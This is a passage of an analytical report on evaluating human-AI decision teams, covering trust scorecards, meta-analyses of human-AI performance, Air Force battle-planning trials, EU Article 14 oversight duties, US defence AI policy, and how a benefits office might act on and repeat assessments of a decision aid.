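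The first attempt, a mock-up for monitoring public opinion on social media, shows how a score can mislead. Forty-three people recruited online watched a recorded tour of one of two versions, and they rated the high-scoring version better on eight of the nine criteria, so the mock-up met its targets. But the team had no suitable dataset for the features it had planned, and feedback from pilot participants and others involved in the project suggested that the design would not make a credible prototype. The team started again with a different task, searching fictional news reports for signs of a terrorist plot.

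The method revealed this at step 6, before anybody had written much software. It is weaker at step 8, where ratings are a standard part of the data but the team is only "highly encouraged" to measure whether the system improves people's decisions. A team short of time could therefore reach step 9 knowing that users like the prototype without knowing whether it improves their decisions.

### Testing high-scoring systems against low-scoring ones

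Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, tested the second READIT alongside a face-matching system called Facewise. They recruited 152 airport security officers for Facewise and 25 Homeland Security intelligence analysts for READIT. After some dropped out or gave unusable results, 146 officers and 23 analysts remained. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a high-scoring or low-scoring version of the system.

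The officers judged whether each of 80 pairs of photographs, half easy and half difficult, showed the same person. They made a first judgment, saw the system's recommendation, and could then change their minds. Both versions of Facewise used the same algorithm. The low-scoring version showed only "same" or "different". The high-scoring version also displayed its confidence, flagged expired or altered identity documents, and offered a page of details about its training data.

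The analysts had about an hour to find the plot and write a 250-word report, which four researchers marked against the known answer. Each analyst then rated their system on the nine criteria, this time from 1 to 4, and completed two established trust questionnaires. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference between versions.

| | Facewise, high | Facewise, low | READIT, high | READIT, low |
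|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard total (9 to 36) | 26.5* | 21.0 | 27.8* | 19.9 |
| Trust, first questionnaire (1 to 7) | 4.62* | 4.18 | 5.11 | 4.42 |
| Trust, second questionnaire (1 to 7) | 4.26 | 4.00 | 4.57 | 3.73 |
| Performance | 77% correct | 75% correct | Report score 2.82 | Report score 3.33 |

The high-scoring versions earned more trust on average, but only one of the four comparisons was significant. For READIT, the part of the second questionnaire about the system's purpose also showed a significant difference. The link between scorecard ratings and trust ratings was much clearer. Whichever version people used, those who rated it highly on the scorecard also tended to say they trusted it. This is good evidence that the scorecard measures something close to trust, but the link probably looks a little stronger than it is, because the same people filled in both forms straight after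 the task, and someone who liked the system would tend to rate it higher on everything.

Neither system showed a significant difference in joint performance between its high- and low-scoring versions. Officers with the high-scoring Facewise were correct about two percentage points more often, or one or two extra pairs out of 80, and took 13.3 seconds per decision instead of 11.3. The figures are consistent with anything from no gain to a gain of about four points, so the extra information may have helped slightly. The READIT result is very weak evidence either way. The group with the low-scoring version wrote better reports, but with only 11 analysts in one group and 12 in the other, a couple of unusually good writers could account for that.

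A rough comparison with the algorithm alone is less encouraging. Salehi and colleagues report that the algorithm was right on about 60% of the difficult pairs and over 95% of the easy ones, which works out to at least 62 of the 80 pairs, or about 78%. The officers who worked with it got 75% or 77%. Because the 60% is approximate, this doesn't prove that the officers made the results worse, but there is no sign that either version helped them do better than the algorithm alone.

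### Why higher trust is not a success by itself

Because both versions of Facewise used the same algorithm, both deserved the same overall trust in their accuracy. If one group trusted it more, either that group trusted it too much or the other trusted it too little, and the questionnaires can't show which. On the easy pairs, an officer does well to accept nearly every recommendation. On the difficult ones, where about four in ten recommendations are wrong, accepting them all helps her only if she would do worse on her own.

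Salehi and colleagues describe a case from a more dangerous setting in which people accepted a wrong recommendation. During the Iraq war, the Patriot missile system identified allied jets as enemy aircraft, and its operators approved the recommendation to fire, killing American and British pilots. A design that made those operators trust the system more would have scored better on a trust questionnaire.

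The Facewise experiment would count as a success if the extra information had led officers to accept more correct recommendations and reject more incorrect ones. Salehi and colleagues say they did not examine whether trust matched performance, but that such an analysis may be possible for Facewise. A researcher could also use the officers' first judgments to count how often the advice corrected a mistake and how often it caused one.

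The high-scoring version of READIT included a chart of topics as bubbles of different sizes, and Cohen and colleagues' design team counted the chart towards seven of the nine criteria. Salehi and colleagues suspect that some analysts thought the big bubbles were the important topics. Size actually showed how normal a topic was, and the analysts were looking for something abnormal. The chart could therefore have raised the score and also led some analysts to the wrong documents.

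The scorecard is still a sensible list of things for a system to disclose. A buyer who sees a zero for uncertainty has good reason to ask the supplier about it. Current evidence suggests that a high total predicts that people will like and trust the system, but nobody has shown that it predicts better decisions.

### Whether people with AI beat the better of the two

A good checklist score may not guarantee a good team, so we also need evidence of how often human-machine teams succeed. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

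They expressed every result as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. This puts experiments on diagnosis and writing on one scale. People with AI did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outperform about 74% of people without it. However, the combination did worse than people or AI, whichever was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

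When people chose from a fixed set of options, as the benefits caseworkers do, the combination of person and AI did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). It did slightly better than either alone when people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). That gain could be chance, because there were only 34 such results, but the difference between the two kinds of task was significant.

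It mattered even more who was better to begin with. Where people were better than the AI, adding the AI produced a gain over both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding people produced a loss (g = −0.54). One group of researchers had tested three tasks with the same design and an equally accurate AI, and two of them show the pattern:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
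| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for overruling the machine. The hypothesis fits the two examples well.

In almost all these experiments, the AI advised and a person made the final decision. Only three gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task. The average loss is therefore evidence against using AI as an adviser more than against human-machine teams in general. Researchers also ran the experiments in laboratories, on tasks they had chosen, and these conditions may not resemble those in an office.

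### What newer studies have changed

Most of those experiments predate the spread of generative AI, which produces text, images or code. In *AutoAnalysis*, a preprint dated October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the analysis for generative systems only. They used AI agents to search for papers, decide which ones qualified and extract the numbers.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
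|---|---|---|
| Systems | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Evidence | 370 results from 74 papers | 1,955 results from 420 papers |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | g = 0.64 | g = 0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two | g = −0.23 | g = −0.35 |

The overall results have barely changed, although the two analyses share almost no studies. The last row is not good evidence of a decline, because the confidence interval for the new figure (−0.52 to −0.18) overlaps heavily with the old interval, and removing a few unusual experiments brings the new figure to −0.20.

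Giving people and the AI different sub-tasks is now associated with better results on both comparisons, whereas in 2024 there were too few such experiments to tell. Explanations from the AI, which made no significant difference in 2024, are now associated with larger gains over people alone. The AI alone did much better than people on decision tasks, but the two were closer on creation tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues treat all these patterns as leads for further experiments, because they tested many overlapping features without correcting for the number of tests. Researchers who divide the work between a person and an AI may also have chosen tasks that suit being divided.

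The main result also calls for caution, for three reasons. First, only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI alone, so the other 88% or so can't show whether the person was needed. Second, when people and the AI are about equally good, one of them will look better by luck, and comparing the team with that one makes the team look slightly worse than it is. Third, the agents may have made mistakes. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage and had a model from a different company check samples of the same size. Its decisions matched the agents' on 90% of abstracts and 83% of full papers, and it found no wrong figures. This is reassuring, but Vaccaro and colleagues call for larger independent audits.

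The analysis also provides little evidence about the newest models. It includes only peer-reviewed experiments, which take months or years to publish, so many of the systems in it were probably well behind the best available in October 2026. A better model helps the person who uses it, but it also raises the score the team has to beat.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has been testing AI for battle planning in its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) series. The planners produce courses of action, or sequences of moves that a commander could order. The name suggests that the series tests teams, and the published results have been striking.

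The first sprint, in mid-2025, showed that machine support can speed up and improve decisions, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025). Breaking Defense (2025) reported the Air Force's claim that AI made planning seven times faster with no more mistakes than people made.

The earlier figure of 30 times as many options comes from the second sprint, and Henley (2025), in *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, calls it an initial result. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports different numbers from a general involved: the algorithm produced ten options in about eight seconds, and the operators produced three in about 16 minutes. That is just over three times as many options, so the two accounts must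 be counting different things. Breaking Defense calculated from the general's numbers that the AI was 400 times faster per option.

The figure of seven times may describe people working with the tools, who still have to read a plan before they use it, while the figure of 400 times describes the algorithm alone. The general also said the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, and a planner in a hurry could easily miss them.

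Operators from Canada and Britain joined the third sprint, and seven teams supplied tools. DVIDS, the US military's media service, reports that people typically took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48% of these were viable and tactically valid. The machines took less than a minute, and 97% of the best machine's plans were valid.

These figures don't measure the team either. For that, the Air Force would have to report how many plans were valid after operators had worked on them with the tools, and how long that took. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, an operator, said some of the AI's outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. If operators spent ten minutes finishing each one, the team would be about twice as fast as people alone, which is useful but much less than the headline figure. If they accepted the plans without changes, it would matter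 most whether they noticed the 3% that were invalid.

The comparison also favours the machines, because it sets typical human performance against the best tool. Suppose seven tools each produced 30 plans and each had a true accuracy of 90%. The luckiest of the seven would be expected to score about 97%. DVIDS doesn't report how many plans each tool produced, so readers can't tell how much of the 97% is luck. Even so, 90% would be far above the humans' 48%, and the machines probably were better at this task as the Air Force set it up.

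Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the organisers saw no AI hallucinations (false or irrelevant outputs) in the third sprint, whereas earlier tests had revealed subtle mistakes. But the simulation could not fully include weather, so people introduced its effects by hand, for instance by declaring an airfield closed. This may have left the machines few chances to repeat the earlier mistake about sensors.

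DVIDS also reports, as a sign of progress, that operators who were sceptical at first came to trust the tools. As with Facewise, this is progress only if the operators also learned when not to trust them.

The Air Force could publish proper team results without much extra work. The War Zone reports that the second sprint pitted human-only teams against human-machine teams, which is most of the comparison needed. ExecutiveGov reports that in a later sprint, researchers collected data on operators' workload, and government-owned software let competing tools run in one test environment. The same crew could therefore try each tool on comparable problems. Including each tool's unedited plans would complete the comparison.

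### Should AI be built and judged for work with people?

If most experiments never measure the team against both alternatives, developers have little reason to improve it. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is a problem across AI research. Researchers usually call a problem solved when an AI working alone beats a person working alone. Since developers build what scores well on tests, Kulveit and colleagues think this steers them towards replacing people, which would probably lower wages and increase inequality.

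They also think it neglects skills a good partner needs, such as asking a clarifying question or admitting uncertainty. They cite work by Bansal and colleagues showing that the most accurate AI can make a worse partner if people find its mistakes harder to predict. The role designers give the AI also matters. In a study by Chen and Chan, non-experts came closer to the quality of experts' writing when a language model commented on their drafts. When the model wrote the first draft, experts did worse because they stuck too closely to it.

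Kulveit and colleagues propose three levels of testing. Every model would first go through cheap tests without a user. Promising designs would then work with simulated users, and systems close to release would work with real people. The proposed measures are the team's results, how smoothly the team works, and what happens to the person, including whether she learns anything and still feels in control.

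The obvious objection to testing with real people is that they are slow, expensive and variable. The three levels are a reasonable answer, as long as evaluators don't stop at the second, which uses simulated users. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users are probably less tired and less biased than real ones, and fatigue and bias cause over-reliance.

A more serious objection is that autonomous systems may soon leave people with so little of the work that the team hardly matters. The 200-claim test in the benefits office shows how this could happen. The caseworkers caught 30% of the aid's errors and rejected 6.25% of its right answers. With an aid that was right 80% of the time, this brought the team to 81%. If the supplier improved the aid to 99% and the caseworkers kept the same habits, the team would be right only 93% of the time:

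0.99 × 0.9375 + 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.931

With these habits, the caseworkers improve accuracy only while the aid is right less than about 83% of the time. If it were right 99% of the time, they would have to reject fewer than one in 330 of its right answers, while still catching 30% of its errors, to improve accuracy. People would probably reject less of a better aid's advice, but they would also check less of it. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that human-AI teams did worse than the AI alone where the AI was already the stronger party, which suggests that this problem occurs in practice.

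Anthropic classifies how people use its AI, and Kulveit and colleagues mention that 52% of the tasks counted as helping a person rather than replacing one, up from 47% in 2025. They treat this as a sign that people still have plenty to do. It is weak evidence against the objection because it covers one company's users, an automatic classifier sorted the tasks, and the share of tasks doesn't show how much of each one the person did.

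Kulveit and colleagues' better reply is that the future share of human work depends partly on what developers aim for. This is plausible, though they argue it mostly from the influence of existing tests, and nobody has yet shown that a team benchmark would change what companies build. An accurate team benchmark could even speed up replacement by showing that the person adds nothing. Kulveit and colleagues mainly ask how much more a person can achieve with AI, which wouldn't reveal this because it leaves out what the AI could achieve alone.

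The objection is strongest for repeated decisions with a right answer that can be checked later. If an organisation's AI is clearly better than people at these decisions, the organisation should stop assuming that a person's approval adds accuracy. The objection is much weaker for work such as deciding what the system is for, hearing an appeal, or noticing that the aid is answering the wrong question. These tasks may take a small share of working hours, but mistakes in them can affect every claim. The office would still need to test how well people do them, which a count of correct recommendations would not measure.

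## Acting on the result and assessing again

In the 200-claim test, the benefits office's caseworkers caught 12 of the aid's 40 wrong recommendations, fewer than the 20 the checklist required. The items on contesting a decision and on equal treatment include a consequence for failure, but the item on catching wrong recommendations doesn't. The head of the office will therefore decide what to do with the aid after seeing the result, when the office has already paid for the aid and may have announced a launch date. It would have been better to write the consequence into the item before the test.

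### Five responses to a failed item

| Response | When it fits | What the record needs | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redesign | The software or the screen causes the failure. | The cause, the change, and the result of a new test | The manager responsible for the aid |
| Restricted use | The failure affects only some claims, users or conditions. | The exact limit, how the software enforces it, and what would lift it | The head of the office |
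| Added training | People lack knowledge that they could acquire. | What they got wrong, and their scores on a new test | The caseworkers' manager |
| Acceptance of the risk | A remedy will take time, or would do more harm than the failure. | The expected harm, the reasons, any temporary protection, an expiry date and a signature | A named person who could pay for a remedy and doesn't gain from an early launch |
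| No release | Nothing else reduces the harm enough. | The reason, and the evidence that would reopen the question | The head of the office |

The right response depends on why the item failed. Training can't help a caseworker who has only three minutes and twenty seconds per claim and needs more time, but it is tempting whatever the cause because it doesn't require changing the software or the launch date. If a caseworker is trained, the record should show how she did on new claims afterward, not just that she attended.

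Restricting the aid works well when its errors are concentrated in one kind of claim. Suppose 114 of the 200 claims came from salaried people and 86 from the self-employed, and the aid was right on 95% of the first group and 60% of the second. About 34 of its 40 errors then involved the self-employed. The software could stop showing recommendations for those claims, and caseworkers would decide them alone, taking ten minutes each. A memo asking caseworkers to take care with the self-employed would take less effort, but they would probably forget it on a busy day.

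Before keeping the aid out of use, the office has to compare the caseworkers' errors with and without it. Caseworkers using the aid made 38 wrong decisions in the test. If caseworkers alone are right on only 70% of claims, they would have made 60. The head of the office could therefore reasonably accept the failed item for a while, provided that somebody has measured the 70% and that the 38 errors are not of a more harmful kind than those caseworkers make alone.

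Whoever accepts the risk should sign a form that states the expected harm, because a form that accepts "an over-reliance rate of 70%" is much easier to sign. The office decides 400 claims a week, so 38 errors in 200 claims would mean 76 errors a week. If half of those are wrongful referrals, 38 people a week will wait for money the office owes them, or nearly 500 people if the acceptance lasts 13 weeks.

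MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the chief AI officer of the US Department of Homeland Security may waive any requirement of the department's AI directive, even a prohibition, if the exception is consistent with law and government-wide policy. The officer must coordinate with the relevant officials and document the technical and operational reasons. Naming the official and requiring reasons is useful, but this is a very broad power for an officer who can also approve uses of AI. A benefits office that copied the procedure should make every exception expire unless someone renews it.

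The assessor should decide whether an item passed, and someone else should decide what to do about the result. If the head of the office could change "not met" to "met", the office would never have to record that it had accepted a risk.

Items marked "not known" or "not tested" also need a response. A trial with a few caseworkers and a fixed end date is sensible if the possible harm is small and the office can undo it. If the aid is already in use when an item fails, the office also has to reopen past decisions, starting with those affecting claimants still waiting for their money.

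### Agreements, guidance and contracts

When acting on an assessment or repeating it is inconvenient, whether a team does so depends on how binding the assessment is. A development team that signs Smith's agreement can drop an item the following week. The CDAO's testing guidance has more authority, but it isn't binding until a commander or programme manager orders people to follow it.

The Defense Department issued six responsible-AI tenets in a 2021 memo without such an order, and projects have applied them unevenly. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the department's AI projects. Most had taken at least first steps to apply the tenets, but four said their project's requirements were not aligned with them, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system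 continuously after deployment. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said "it's not a department instruction", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The ten projects are a small sample of the 378 uses of AI that the department reported, and some were at an early stage, so the figures are a reason for concern but not a reliable estimate of how common these problems are.

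A contract can make payment depend on meeting a checklist item. The benefits office might hold back a fifth of the price until 90% of overrides in a busy month take under 30 seconds. The contract would have to specify what counts as busy, who runs the test, whether abandoned forms count as failures, and who pays for a second test. Without those details, the supplier could blame the office's staffing for a bad result.

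Some items don't belong in the supplier's contract. For example, the share of errors that caseworkers catch depends partly on the screen and partly on how many claims their managers assign them. A supplier would be foolish to tie its payment to that share if the office could triple the caseload after signing. The office could instead require the supplier to pass the item at an agreed pace of work, then hold its own managers to that pace.

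A contract is also the best place to secure what a later assessor will need, such as access to logs and notice of updates. The Pentagon already requires something similar for AI tools that help write its proprietary software. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, under an instruction in effect since September 2026, suppliers must guarantee in the contract that they will not share government data or use it to train outside models, and must let designated authorities audit and monitor use.

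US government buyers could copy good contract terms from one another, but they often don't. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* reports that GAO reviewed 13 AI purchases and found that key agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from them, which limits their ability to reuse effective terms. Another weakness of contracts is that a benefits office's claimants are not parties to them, so claimants can probably do little if the office decides not to enforce a term that protects them.

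### Article 14 and the EU's assessment list

The law can make a checklist item a duty that neither the supplier nor the office can waive. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does this for human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include some used in hiring, credit scoring, medicine and public administration. A European version of the benefits aid would almost certainly count as high-risk.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The developer must build in oversight measures, identify measures for the organisation using the system to carry out, or both. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The article also lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do.

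The EU also has a voluntary checklist, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, which an expert group appointed by the Commission published in July 2020. It contains questions for organisations to ask about their own systems, grouped under seven headings, the first of which is human agency and oversight. The table compares the two on four subjects.

| Subject | Article 14: overseers must be able to | Assessment List: the organisation asks itself | What both leave open |
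|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | Understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies | Did we tell users about its limitations and error rates? | How well they must understand |
| Output | Interpret it correctly | Do we survey users on whether they understand its decisions? | How many misreadings are acceptable |
| Over-reliance | Remain aware that people tend to rely on such systems too much | Do we have procedures to prevent it? | How much is too much |
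| Stopping | Halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar | Is there a stop button or a procedure for aborting safely? | How quickly it must work |

The list is more demanding than the article on over-reliance because it covers prevention, while the article's clause requires only awareness. The benefits office's caseworkers could all know that people tend to trust computers too much and still accept 28 of 40 wrong recommendations. A regulator could reply that oversight that misses 70% of errors is not "effective", as the article also requires, but the article doesn't specify what share of errors oversight must catch.

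One part of Article 14 is already close to being an assessable item. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, nobody may act on the result until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers who consider this rule disproportionate may exempt police, border and asylum authorities.

Technical standards are supposed to supply more of the detail, but the EU's standardisation committee is still preparing them. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that once the EU publishes a standard in its Official Journal, a system that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching duties. The standard's contents will therefore matter at least as much as the article. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive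 experiments on whether oversight works. If the standard requires only a checklist, a developer could comply without anyone testing whether the people overseeing the system catch its errors.

The duties were due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the benefits aid, from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. Until the duties apply, a European office that wants Article 14's protections for its claimants has to write them into its contract.

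### US defence policy in late 2026

The CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, after President Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that existing programmes continue and that the order does not require changes to regulations or contracts.

The office's Responsible AI Toolkit, a set of resources for assessing AI projects, also has a new name. CDAO's *Responsible AI (RAI) Toolkit* page offered help with "potential risks and ethical considerations". CDAO's *AI Assurance (AIA) Toolkit* page, which appears to be newer, mentions only the risks, although it still refers to the department's ethical principles. Under both names, the toolkit is for self-evaluation by project teams.

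The rules on autonomous weapons have more force. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) applies across the department. It requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment, unless the weapon meets specific exemptions, according to Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive*. The 2023 version added a flowchart of go/no-go decisions, though experts told Breaking Defense that the update imposed no major new limits.

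That version is probably still in force. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the department does not appear to have published a new version by late November.

The update matters for systems such as Maven because the definitions determine which systems get the senior review. CSIS, a Washington research institute, wants the department to treat the software-driven process of finding and striking a target as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* calls for tighter definitions within the existing directive. An assessor of a targeting aid should find out early whether the directive covers it, because the toolkit may be the strongest check on a system outside the directive.

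The January 2026 AI strategy, an order from the secretary, pushes towards fewer checks. In it, the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, lists test and evaluation among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding. It sets up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not based in statute, and directs the CDAO to align all existing AI guidance with the strategy. Defense One (2026) counted responsible AI among the blockers, but the memo's own passage on responsible AI is narrower and concerns ideological "tuning" and suppliers' limits on lawful military use. The strategy also requires an "any lawful use" clause in contracts for AI services, so a supplier could no longer invoke its own usage policy to restrict a lawful mission.

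The strategy requires the CDAO to track deployment speed, usage, and mission impact, and makes usage and mission impact the main basis for future funding. Mission impact could include the team results missing from so many military tests. Usage is a dangerous measure by itself because it rises when operators accept everything the machine suggests.

It has also become harder for an outside assessor to name the person who would accept a risk, though someone inside the department presumably knows. GAO found that the responsible AI division had filled three of its ten posts, and that the council where officials discuss such problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) quotes Representative Don Bacon, who saw no shortage of principals but "too little clarity in who is responsible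 for what". *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office's website listed only two officials after the renaming, and that Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who runs the Maven programme.

### Should the checks be binding?

The best argument for lighter checks is that delay does harm too. A military base without drone defences is exposed while officials review them, and claimants wait longer if an office refuses a tool that would speed up sound decisions. Defense Secretary Hegseth has said that the Pentagon now treats barriers in testing and contracting as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. His strategy memo also asserts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That may be true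 of some systems, but the memo gives no evidence that it is true in general, and it can't hold equally for a scheduling assistant and a system that ranks targets.

Regulators can also set binding rules before anyone knows how to test compliance, which is partly why the EU postponed Article 14. If people must complete a form to get permission, some will tick the boxes without doing the checks, as probably happened with Ontario's surgical checklist.

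GAO's review and Madaio and colleagues' interviews both suggest that people tend to skip voluntary checks under pressure. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same as "operationally effective AI", because testing shows operators a system's strengths and limits. If he is right, skipping the test saves time only until the system fails in use. The Pentagon's independent test office is already stretched. In February 2026, it was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route for new weapons, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*.

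The Pentagon's rules for counter-drone systems suggest a way to speed up checks without abandoning them. According to the announcement reprinted in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, officials must reuse earlier test data where they can and grant conditional or time-limited approvals when testing supports a low or manageable risk. If they refuse approval, they must write down why. (Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the guidance in November; see Vincent (2026), *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.) A benefits office could borrow most of this, but it should also require written reasons for approvals, since otherwise a busy official will find it easier to approve than refuse.

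It seems best to make a few checklist items binding and leave the rest to judgment. For the benefits office, the binding items would be those whose failure leaves claimants without money and those that protect their right to contest a decision. The people who want the AI system launched shouldn't be able to waive these items by themselves, because the claimants bear the risk and did not choose the system.

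### When an assessment expires

An assessment describes one version of a system, used by particular people for a particular purpose. Under the counter-drone rules, the armed services repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use only if a material change creates a new risk. This is sensible for hardware, but it would miss two of the most common ways a human-machine team gets worse. Caseworkers can lose their skill, or stop reading the claims, while the aid stays the same.

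The benefits office therefore needs triggers for changes in people as well as in software. The numbers in this schedule are illustrative.

| Trigger | How the office notices | Items to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier updates the aid. | The contract requires 30 days' notice. The office also reruns 50 fixed claims every week and looks for changed recommendations. | The aid's accuracy alone, equal treatment, caseworkers' predictions of the aid, errors caught |
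| New people use it. | A fifth of the caseworkers have joined since the last test. | Predictions, awareness of limits and errors caught, for the newcomers |
| The office puts it to a new use. | Somebody asks to use it for housing claims. | Every item, after asking again whose values count and who could be harmed |
| Caseworkers lose skill. | Every six months, they decide a set of claims without the aid. | Accuracy alone, and time to recover when the aid goes down |
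| Reliance changes. | Outside specialists' monthly rechecks show caseworkers catching fewer errors, or the logs show them opening fewer records. | Errors caught, workload, and interviews about why |
| Nothing seems to have changed. | A year has passed. | Every item that could stop the aid |

The weekly rerun catches updates that the supplier forgot to mention. It works because the aid gives the same answer to the same claim. An agent built on a large language model may answer the same claim differently from one run to the next, so the office would have to run each claim several times and look for a shift in the pattern of answers. Keeping a record of versions also helps. The Pentagon's software instruction requires teams to record which models and versions they used to generate or test code, so that someone can later trace a fault to one of them.

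Skill declines slowly, which makes the loss hard to detect. Suppose caseworkers working without the aid were right on 70% of claims when it was introduced and 60% two years later. If the office tests 200 claims each time, it has only slightly more than a 50% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. It would need about 350 claims each time for an 80% chance. The office could spread these over several weeks, and the practice without the aid would also help caseworkers maintain their skill, which was one of Bainbridge's concerns.

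Monthly figures on reliance are even noisier. If the specialists recheck 50 claims a month, about ten will involve a wrong recommendation. Caseworkers who really catch 30% of errors would catch one or none of the ten in about 15% of months. If the office reacted to each of those months, it would raise a false alarm roughly twice a year, so it should look at six months together. The logs can give an earlier warning. If caseworkers opened the earnings records for 80% of claims in January and 35% in June, it is worth rerunning the test on errors, though the drop alone doesn't prove that they are missing more errors.

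### An update to the benefits aid

Suppose the supplier announces a new version that is right on 90% of claims instead of 80%. The office begins with the test that takes the least effort and runs both versions overnight on the 200 claims that outside specialists have already investigated. The supplier must never have seen these claims, or it could have tuned the aid to them.

The new version gets 180 claims right, against 160 for the old one. It corrects 28 of the old errors but makes eight mistakes on claims that the old version got right. Caseworkers may have learned over the past year where they can trust the aid, so they may no longer check the kinds of claims where those eight errors occur. The two versions disagree on 36 claims. These are the best claims for the prediction task, because they show whether a caseworker still expects the aid to behave like the old version.

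Next, the office repeats the test on errors caught. This costs more with the better aid, because it now takes about 400 new claims to produce 40 wrong recommendations, and specialists have to investigate each claim. If its contract allows this, the office can keep the old version running until the results are in.

The equal-treatment item takes longest. The office can run the new version overnight on valid claims from its last round and compare how often it recommends referral in each group. A large gap would be reason enough to reject the update. But the item also covers what caseworkers do with the recommendations, and collecting enough new decisions would again take at least 27 weeks. The head of the office could approve the new version for that period, with the overnight result and an end date on record.

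But if the supplier releases a new version every six months, the office will never finish this item for any version. It would have to use the contract to limit updates to one a year, or combine results from versions that make almost identical recommendations on the old claims.
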